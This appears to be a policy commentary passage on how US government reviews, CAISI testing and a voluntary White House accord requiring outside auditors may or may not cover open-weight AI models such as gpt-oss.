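In August 2026 White House officials said the government would review only closed models for potential security risks, though this could change as the technology advances, Will noted, citing The New York Times. An agency choosing gpt-oss therefore can't count on such a review. CAISI has tested several open-weight models, but mostly for capability, political slant and resistance to known attacks. The policy leaves out the models that most need an outside reviewer, since an agency that downloads them may have no supplier to question. A possible reason is that the government can ask for changes to a closed model after a review but can't recall weights that are already public.

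The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed on 29 September, could fill part of this gap. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. All but Anthropic and SpaceX have released the open-weight models that agencies and their contractors already use.

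It is not settled whether the auditors will look at those releases. The commitments apply to companies, so an audit of how OpenAI protects its training systems could cover gpt-oss along with the closed models, or it could cover only the products OpenAI sells. Much will depend on the minimum standards for internal controls, which are due by 31 January 2027. If the standards extend to open releases, an auditor might see training data that no agency has seen, and could check who had been able to alter it. The six companies do not include Moonshot, DeepSeek, or the people who upload modified copies of other developers' models.
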